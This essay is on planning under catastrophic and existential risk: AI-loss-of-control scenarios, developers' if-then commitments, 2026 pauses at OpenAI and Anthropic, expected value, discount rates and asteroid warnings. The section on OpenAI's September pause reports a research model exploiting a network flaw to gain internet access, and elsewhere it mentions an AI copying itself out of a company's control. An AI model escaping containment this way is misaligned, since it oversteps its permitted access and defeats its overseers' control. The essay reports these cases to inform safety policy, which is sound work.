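The team began with four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight types of scenario. They then judged whether each government capability would apply in a scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and how much harm it might do to others.

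The team has so far rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, and nobody outside it has checked the ratings. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If that result holds with more raters, a government could start on both before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The ranking changed when the team counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis with limited side effects. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

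In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute. If each of the 12 independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only

0.9¹² ≈ 28%.

A government that spreads its money thinly might then gain very little, because any remaining gap could make the whole response fail. This is the opposite of diminishing returns, and it weakens the case for a mixed portfolio.

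The rankings also depend on which scenarios the team included. The team weighted all scenarios equally, which raises the same problem as counting futures in Robust Decision Making. Its scenarios fit a world of rapid AI progress better than one of slow progress. The selection of scenarios mattered a lot in an American exercise, where 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards that threat.

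Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that scenarios can't support trade-offs unless someone also estimates how likely and how harmful they are. For example, a government that can afford only one of two defences learns little from hearing that each would help in six scenarios. They suggest that developers trace the steps from each hazard to the harm it could cause and estimate the risk. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with limits set in advance. The nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors combine such estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events.

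Those industries mostly have far more relevant data than AI developers do. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the data on AI are sparse and the risks are changing fast, so they would rely partly on structured expert judgment and state the uncertainty openly. A government could combine the two approaches by using scenarios to find out which probabilities would change its choice, as RAND did for terrorism insurance, and then asking experts to estimate only those.

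### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply specified safeguards or stop if its AI reaches a specified dangerous capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) applies two capability thresholds to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. AI with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so it must have adequate safeguards before release. AI with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development.

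These commitments are adaptive plans that use AI capability as the signal instead of sea level. Mengesha and colleagues say they partly remove the need for prediction. Like the town with its barrier, the developer still needs a forecast that covers the lead time.

Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a developer needs a year to build safeguards. The ability will double three times in that year, so the developer must start when the ability is at one eighth of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, it will double six times in the year. A developer that still started at one eighth would finish its safeguards when the ability was eight times the dangerous level. To finish in time, it would need to start at one sixty-fourth.

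Competing companies also set different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether an AI has crossed one. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to relax the required safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without them. This protects Anthropic from falling behind a less careful rival, but one company's failure to apply safeguards could then weaken safety at another.

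Existing triggers also miss some situations, such as Mengesha's example of an AI that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their planned responses to a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Organisations might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act on their own trigger. Companies may resist this, because vague plans leave them more freedom and a stronger bargaining position with regulators.

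### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in 2026, announcing the first pause on 18 August. The month before, an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shown that the company could not rely on isolated computer systems alone to contain its most capable models. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra models "may have a critical level of cyber capability", so it applied its strictest security rules to all work on them. Many projects stayed on hold until they met the new standard. This was close to carrying out an if-then commitment, and the company acted without waiting for proof that the models had crossed the threshold.

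The second pause followed a security failure. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the network settings to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains these models without live internet access and has its strongest models search continually for ways out. It can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

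The September pause shows that a leading company can stop its most important work, fix a problem and resume. It is much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for six months while its rivals continued. The pause also began only after the model had got out. That was soon enough because the model's access was limited, but a more serious first failure might leave no chance to respond.

The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes an essay of 30 November in which OpenAI said that the 11-day pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The company often has to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. It wants shared rules that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

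Other companies have also slowed some of their work. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused some training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it.

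### Has AI reached the trigger?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point at which the company's AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Before reaching that threshold, Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026, the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold and invited METR to examine the claim.

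METR's report of 5 November left it unclear whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. Its best guess was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which is almost exactly at the threshold, but Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped it up by a factor of 1.7. So Anthropic has roughly reached the threshold if all of the acceleration counts, but not if only AI's share does. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company appears to have crossed it already.

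METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times also leaves room for dispute, because a threshold of 2 would fall inside it. A company that acts only when it is confident of having crossed that threshold would do nothing yet, while one that acts as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, as OpenAI did in August, would already be acting. When the range is this wide, an if-then commitment needs to state how much evidence is enough, as well as where the threshold is.

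Different measures also give very different impressions. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. Companies can't count on today's tests remaining useful, either. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

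OpenAI has suggested basing shared thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A common measure would make companies easier to compare. But Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores measure a source of danger rather than the harm itself, which also depends on who uses the AI and what defences they face.

Outsiders would have had trouble detecting the acceleration at Anthropic on their own. Thezvi notes that a single jump in ability, followed by progress at the old pace, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. The sustained acceleration became clear only when METR included unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR that evidence voluntarily, so a government that wanted to enforce such a trigger would need its own right to test unreleased models.

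## What changes when the whole of civilisation is at stake?

A grower who misjudges the frost loses one season's seedlings and can do better the next year. An existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its prospects, would leave no chance to try again. Planners facing such a risk also lack most of what makes everyday uncertainty manageable.

Planners for a whole civilisation cannot rely on repetition. Gains and losses average out over thousands of small bets, but humanity has only one history. Planners also cannot look up how other civilisations fared, the way an insurer looks up fires in similar buildings.

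Insurance doesn't work at this scale, because it relies on people who escape a loss to pay those who suffer it. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) notes that the losses from a disaster are naturally limited if it affects only a small part of what a society owns. Extreme climate change, by contrast, could reduce the welfare of the whole planet at once.

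People also learn from disasters they survive. After a plane crash, investigators study the wreckage and airlines change their procedures, but nobody could do this after human extinction. Smaller disasters can still provide some evidence. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests that if a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common disasters, researchers can check it against how often those occur. This works well for asteroids, which come in all sizes, but not for a danger that has no small version.

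### Risks that add up

If a civilisation has a 0.1% chance of destruction every year, its chance of surviving for a thousand years is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Halving the yearly risk would raise this to 61%. But any constant yearly risk, however small, will almost certainly destroy the civilisation eventually. To have a good chance of lasting indefinitely, the civilisation must keep reducing the risk. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90%.

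Planners who don't know the yearly risk can't use their average estimate in this calculation. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is now 53%, the average of 90% at the lower risk and 15% at the higher one.

Averages can also mislead people about repeated bets. Suppose a player starts with £100 and tosses a fair coin, which multiplies her money by 1.5 if it lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. Her expected wealth after one round is

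(0.5 × £150) + (0.5 × £60) = £105,

a gain of 5%. If she keeps playing with all her money, though, she will get about as many tails as heads. One of each multiplies her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible results is about £13,150, but the typical player has 52p and only 14% of players have made a profit. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

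### What the coin shows about expected value

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) argue that an average over possible outcomes matters only if people pool their results or if it matches what one person experiences over time. They think a single player should maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead of the average, because she can't share in the winnings of the lucky few.

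The same coin can be a good bet under different conditions. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) points out that someone who makes many separate bets at the same time will probably gain about 5% overall, because the wins and losses add up instead of multiplying. If a player who bets repeatedly stakes only a quarter of her wealth each time, it also grows, by about 0.6% a round in the long run. But players don't automatically find such a strategy. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that software agents trained to play this game with a standard method still lost money, though less than a player who always stakes everything.

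Economists reply that they solved this problem long ago. If every halving of the player's wealth would hurt her equally, the bet lowers her expected utility, so under the standard theory she should refuse it. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, add that the theory only compares the possible outcomes of a choice, even one made just once, and doesn't require anyone to receive the average result.

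They also give an example in which maximising growth leads to an absurd choice. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she ends up with less than a cent. Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying her wealth by 10, but otherwise divides it by a number with 200,000 zeros. Process B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending up with $10 million. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because B's rare losses are so extreme.

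Toda goes further in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (2023) and accuses Peters and his collaborators of producing few testable claims. In a September 2026 revision of their paper, Peters and Adamou say their theory predicts that people will become more or less cautious when the way their wealth grows changes, and that recent experiments support this. Doctor and colleagues had criticised an early experiment of this kind, partly because it paid people for only 10 of their 312 choices.

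The coin example shows why maximising expected money is a poor strategy when losses compound. It gives no reason to stop weighing outcomes by their probability, as long as people also consider how bad each loss would be. The growth rule is a poor guide to extinction. If a civilisation could lose everything, its average growth rate is minus infinity whether the yearly chance is 1% or 50%, so the rule gives no reason to prefer the smaller risk.

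### When a reassuring calculation may be wrong

Experts sometimes calculate that the chance of a catastrophe is tiny. Ord and colleagues point out that such a figure is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure in the experts' report. Suppose it is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The first term is then about one in a billion, while the second is

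1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of doses wrong, although patients' lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 the physicists who designed the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

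The formula matters most for very small risks. If a report puts the risk at 10%, allowing for the chance that the report is wrong hardly changes the figure. But if it puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any mistake will mean the true risk is higher.

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. One fear involved strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential study put the risk of such a disaster at less than 2 in a billion for each year that an American collider operated. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

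The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider was stronger because it relied on several arguments. Physicists argued that any black holes the collider made would evaporate almost immediately. Even if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. And if they could survive and consume the Earth quickly, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a million. Arguments that share an assumption provide less protection, because one mistake could invalidate them all.

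*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure of a long argument. But the formula doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous, because the overall risk also depends on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what this is. A physicist might reasonably think that a disaster would be extremely unlikely even if the safety argument were faulty. If that chance were one in a billion, the overall risk would be no higher than one in a billion.

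Some critics worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than holding it. They recommend that independent teams repeat the calculations and that one group of experts try to show that the risk is real.

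### The dismal theorem

Weitzman asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody can put a limit on how bad the outcome might be. He assumed, as economists often do, that an extra pound is worth more to people when they are poor. In one common version, its value quadruples each time someone's consumption halves.

Suppose climate change could halve the world's consumption once, twice or many times over. To value a pound set aside for that future, an economist multiplies the probability of each outcome by what the pound would be worth in it. If each further halving is a fifth as likely as the one before, the amounts shrink and have a finite total:

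1 + 4/5 + (4/5)² + … = 5.

If each further halving is a third as likely, the amounts grow by a factor of 4/3 each time and the total is infinite.

Weitzman's dismal theorem gives a reason to expect an infinite total. Even if outcomes follow an ordinary bell curve, analysts must estimate the curve's width from limited data. Allowing for error in that estimate gives the distribution "fat tails", meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls relatively slowly. For example, the probability of n halvings might fall in proportion to 1/n¹⁰, while the value of a pound rises in proportion to 4ⁿ. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, and this would be true with any other power in place of 10. More data would thin the tail, but never enough to make the total finite.

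Weitzman combined 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide and added an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soil. He estimated about a 5% chance that temperatures would eventually rise by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that they would rise by more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", and climate scientists have since narrowed the range.

He made the total finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below some floor, such as 1% or 0.1% of its present level, and did not conclude that society should spend an infinite amount. But the total then depends heavily on the floor. In the example where each halving is a third as likely as the last, counting up to ten halvings gives a total about three and a half times as large as stopping at six.

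Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem requires very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive. Fat tails alone are also not enough to produce an infinite total, as the one-fifth example shows. Nordhaus also argued that evidence about ancient climates puts an upper limit on warming, and that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough to make the total infinite.

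He also objects that the theorem doesn't account for what any policy would achieve. The very worst outcomes, however bad they are, shouldn't affect the choice between policies if no policy could prevent them.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman had already replied that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on details nobody understands. Both agree that extreme outcomes can matter a lot. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks they disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities economists should consider when they give advice. An economist can test whether the exact worst case matters by repeating the analysis with worse and worse cases included. If the best policy soon stops changing, it doesn't.

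### Does survival hide the danger?

People who study past disasters will never find one that wiped out their own ancestors. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore lead people to underestimate such risks. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a related objection to the safety case for the American collider. That case relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but observers would find that their own planet had survived even if most planets had been destroyed.

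Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is not misleading in this way. He imagines a planet where each supervolcanic eruption might kill everyone. The survivors want to know how often eruptions happen.

Suppose half of all eruptions are fatal, and the survivors find 2 eruptions in 8 generations. Taking 25% as the chance of an eruption in each generation could underestimate the risk. If the true chance were 40%, survivors would also see eruptions in about 25% of generations, because many of the planets with more eruptions would have no survivors to count them. Given that people survived, this record is about 1.4 times as likely if the true chance is 40% as it is if the true chance is 25%.

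However, survival is itself evidence. The chance of lasting 8 generations is 34% if the eruption rate is 25%, but only 17% if it is 40%. This favours the lower rate by about 2 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour 25% by about 1.5 to 1, which is exactly what the record would show if eruptions never killed anyone. The two effects always cancel. If q is the chance of surviving an eruption and r is the eruption rate, the probability of surviving n generations with k eruptions is proportional to

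qᵏrᵏ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The factor qᵏ is the same for every possible rate, so it doesn't change how likely one rate is relative to another. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also concludes that people can ignore the effect, though its author is very unsure of this.

The dispute is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. Thomas compares the survivors to a historian on Mars, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She can clearly count the survival of life on Earth as evidence of low risk, and Thomas argues that people on Earth should reach the same estimate. Someone who thinks observers can learn nothing from their own existence will reject this step.

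If Thomas is right, humanity's long history is good evidence that natural risks are low. With a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000, and humans have been around for far longer. This evidence doesn't help much with risks from new technology, because nobody has lived with them for long.

### An asteroid that missed

Asteroid risks are easier to estimate, because astronomers understand the physics and can keep taking measurements. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By late January, astronomers estimated a more than 1% chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) records that the estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell below 1% two days later. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025) soon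 reported that it was down to 0.004%.

The rise to 3.1% was not a mistake, because better measurements can raise the estimated chance of a collision even when the asteroid is going to miss. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and the Earth is on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. If new measurements shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If further measurements shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero. IAWN had warned in its first notice that the probability could reach a few tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%.

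Officials had agreed in advance what to do at each level of risk. UNDRR's *Near-Earth Object* explains that IAWN issues a warning if an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The 1% threshold is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Space agencies start planning a mission if the possible impact is also within 50 years and the object is larger than 50 metres, according to SMPAG, the international group that would advise on such a mission. The asteroid 2024 YR4, at about 60 metres, met both standards. Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth asteroids* reports that the United Nations formally notified all its member states, for the first time under a 2015 resolution.

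Three teams, one at NASA and two in Europe, calculated the probability independently, and their first estimates were within 20% of one another. This is the kind of checking Ord and colleagues recommend, although the teams used the same observations and laws of motion. The warning system also had more time than it needed. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) reports that, by March 2026, new measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope had ruled out a collision with the Moon as well.

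2024 YR4 was never a threat to civilisation. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* says that an object of its size could severely damage a local region. For an asteroid that could kill billions of people, 1% would be far too high a threshold for starting to prepare, because even an expensive precaution would break even at a much lower probability.

Forecasters who disagree about the chance of extinction from AI don't have measurements like these to show which estimate is closer to the truth, nor do they share a well-tested theory. People therefore have to choose how to act while the disagreement continues.

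### When precaution forbids everything

The precautionary principle is one response to an unknown risk of catastrophe. In its strongest form, it forbids any action that might cause a catastrophe, even if nobody can show that it will. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option, including doing nothing.

Consider a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles might disrupt the rains that billions of people depend on, but without them, warming might itself cause a collapse. The principle therefore forbids both spraying and not spraying. People often miss this because they notice the dangers of a new technology more readily than the dangers of going without it.

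In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, based on conditions that John Rawls had set out for choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Gardiner would use that rule only when:

- decision-makers have no reliable probabilities
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable results
- the outcomes they are considering are realistic.

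Suppose a country can get its electricity from wind farms or, slightly more cheaply, from a new type of reactor. If experts think the reactor could realistically contaminate a continent but can't say how likely this is, all four conditions hold and the country should choose wind. With the reflective particles, both options could have unacceptable results, so neither is cautious and Gardiner's principle doesn't apply.

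The narrower principle does not forbid everything, but it offers no guidance in many of the hardest cases. Advanced AI may be one of them, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will not agree that the gains matter little. Deciding which outcomes are realistic also requires at least a rough idea of their probability, which the decision-makers were supposed to lack.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable. Engineers who worried about the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, had no large set of trials to draw on. The larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. But if this principle has no limit, someone could use it to justify almost any demand by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, which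 is a good answer for AI but leaves the general problem unsolved.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard that problem is. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then to exchange that for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, so the expected number of years rises almost tenfold.

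After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years of life, but the chance that it works is less than 1 in 10²¹. She will almost certainly die that night. Each exchange seemed sensible, but by making all of them she gave up a guaranteed year of life.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must have one of three unattractive features. Under a *reckless* theory, we should give up a certain benefit, however large, for a minute chance of something sufficiently better. Under a *timid* theory, we should sometimes reject a tiny drop in probability, however much larger the prize becomes. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

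Maximising expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, and timid if there is one, because a prize near the limit can hardly get any better. A limit may be plausible for one person's extra years of life, but it is less plausible for the number of people saved, since the millionth life matters as much as the first.

Both kinds of theory have further problems. A timid theory can make the best choice today depend on what happened in distant parts of the universe that nobody can affect, because a limit on total value makes an extra benefit count for less if a lot of good already exists elsewhere. A reckless theory prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite reward. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if someone is unsure which theory is right and handles that uncertainty by maximising expected value, even a slight belief in a reckless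 theory will make her choices reckless.

Small risks add up, so a rule of ignoring all probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million or less, can permit a probable disaster. If a million people each take a separate one in a million risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes it is about 63%, yet the rule would let each of them ignore the risk.

Planners don't need to solve the paradox to act on larger risks. Under any sensible theory, the 3.1% chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth was high enough to justify more observations, and the 1% and 6% estimates for extinction by 2100 are high enough to justify action. The paradox becomes a practical problem when the case for a policy depends on a probability like one in a trillion. Planners should then also ask whether the policy might be as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, as with the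 pencil.

### When one actor can decide for everyone

The choices discussed so far each had a single decision-maker. In practice, many governments, companies and laboratories may each be able to take a risk that affects everyone, and they will estimate that risk differently.

Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out the same dangerous experiment. It would do more harm than good, and each laboratory has a 90% chance of recognising this. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

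1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

When several laboratories are each able to take a risky step, the one that takes it is likely to be the one that has most underestimated the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every laboratory is careful and wants what is best for humanity. It gets worse as more laboratories gain the ability to act, and even worse if the one that acts keeps most of the profit while everyone shares the risk.

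If at least six of the ten laboratories had to approve the experiment, the chance that it went ahead would fall to about 1 in 7,000. This holds only if the laboratories make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same faulty safety report, a vote provides no protection.

Giving everyone a veto causes the opposite problem. If the experiment were safe and valuable, and each of the ten laboratories had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, there would be a 65% chance that at least one blocked it. A majority vote reduces both kinds of mistake, but a group may reasonably require more than a majority if the possible harm is permanent and the benefit can wait.

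Such a vote requires an institution that can enforce the result. Courts might sometimes provide a check. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* examines how judges could assess dangerous experiments when they can't settle the science. But a national court can't stop a laboratory in another country. Even without an international body with that power, a laboratory could compare its estimate with the other laboratories' estimates before it acts. If nine of the ten laboratories think the experiment is too dangerous, the tenth has good reason to doubt its judgment.

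## What changes when the people affected are not yet born?

People who will be born in 2150 can't give today's planners their own estimates of the risks from a flood wall or a reactor, vote on it, consent to it or bargain for compensation. They also can't help the planners correct a harmful plan, because the planners will have died before anyone it harms can complain. Planners can safely assume that future people will need clean water and prefer not to be ill, but they can be much less sure how those people would weigh a forest against a higher income.

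People alive today have to decide how much the interests of people not yet born count. Governments do this whenever they choose a discount rate, often without saying so.

### The Ramsey formula

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which benefits and costs count for less the later they arrive. At a rate r, a benefit that arrives in t years is worth its full amount divided by (1 + r)ᵗ today. The effect is large even within one lifetime. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives the example of vaccinating ten-year-olds against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. The median age at diagnosis is 50, so the benefit comes about 40 years after the cost. Each dollar of that benefit counts as less than 7 cents today at a 7% rate, and as 45 cents at 2%. The vaccine is fairly cheap and cuts cases of the cancer by 90%, yet at 7% it might not appear worth its price.

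Economists usually explain the rate with a formula named after the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg.

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The product ηg reduces the weight on future benefits because the people who receive them will probably be richer. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), discounts later wellbeing only because it comes later. Some economists also use δ to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit.

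The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government. Stern called for large, immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus favoured starting slowly and doing more later.

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £1 million in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,700 |

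Stern's rate justifies spending about 53 times as much as Nordhaus's to secure the same benefit. Much of the argument was about δ, but the difference in δ explains only part of the gap. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ and kept his other numbers, his rate would have been 4.1% and the benefit would have been worth £18,000.

### Growth, extinction and impatience

Discounting for growth reflects a judgment that a benefit matters less when it goes to someone richer. If growth continues, people in a century will be much richer than people today, so money spent on them goes from the poorer to the richer. But this argument relies on an average, and a family that loses its farm to the sea in 2126 may be poorer than most families now. If people as a whole become poorer, g is negative, and the same reasoning supports giving future benefits more weight.

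Some benefits also don't lose value as incomes rise. An extra year of healthy life is probably worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. For this reason, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance from the British finance ministry, leaves out the growth term for effects on health and discounts them at 1.5%.

The possibility of extinction is another reason to discount, since a future benefit is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Stern's δ of 0.1% a year reflects only this risk, and implies about a 10% chance that humanity won't last the century. Few people object to discounting for extinction, but the figure is a guess. Planners also shouldn't treat the risk as fixed if the policy they are assessing would reduce it.

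People disagree about pure time preference, which means giving less weight to people's welfare just because it comes later. Ramsey thought it indefensible, and many philosophers agree that when someone is born matters no more than where. At Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year, one death today counts for as much as 4.4 deaths in a century, or about 1,700 in five centuries, even if the risk of extinction is zero.

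Economists have replied that a δ near zero demands absurd sacrifices. In a simple model without technological progress, if capital earns a return of k, the best share of income to save is

(k − δ)/(ηk).

With k at 4% and Stern's values for δ and η, this share is 97.5%. The economist Partha Dasgupta used that result to criticise Stern, but he blamed the low η rather than the low δ. Raising η to 2 cuts the share to 49%, and technological progress would lower it further by making later generations richer without any saving.

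Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference by arguing that people may care more about themselves and those close to them than about strangers, and that morality doesn't require them to give all their wealth to the future. The British philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that parents may favour their own children. But this doesn't entitle anyone to inflict serious harm on strangers, or justify reducing concern for future people by the same percentage every year for ever.

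Nordhaus argues from market returns. If private investments earn 5.5% a year, a pound invested for a century grows to about £211, while a public project that earns 1.4% turns it into about £4. Choosing the project could therefore leave future people worse off. This objection is strong if someone would actually invest the pound and leave it untouched for a hundred years, but no government can bind its successors to do that. Market rates also leave out the preferences of young children and future generations, who are sure to feel the effects of today's regulations (Broughel, 2023).

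### What happens when the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose a planner thinks that the right discount rate for the whole of the next century is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. In 1998 Weitzman showed that she should average the present values at the two rates, rather than the rates themselves. A benefit of £1 million in a hundred years is worth about £370,000 today at 1% and about £1,150 at 7%, so the average is about £185,000. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same result, while the average rate of 4% gives about £20,000.

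Over ten years, the same odds give an effective rate of about 3.5%. The rate falls over longer periods because the 7% case contributes less and less to the average, and it approaches 1%, the lowest rate the planner considers possible.

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier reached the opposite result by averaging what money invested today would be worth in the future. If the planner invests £1 today, it will grow to £2.70 in a century at 1%, or £868 at 7%. The average is £435, a yearly return of 6.3%. A project should have to match that return, so £1 million in a century is worth only about £2,300 now. On this calculation, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate the further ahead the planner looks.

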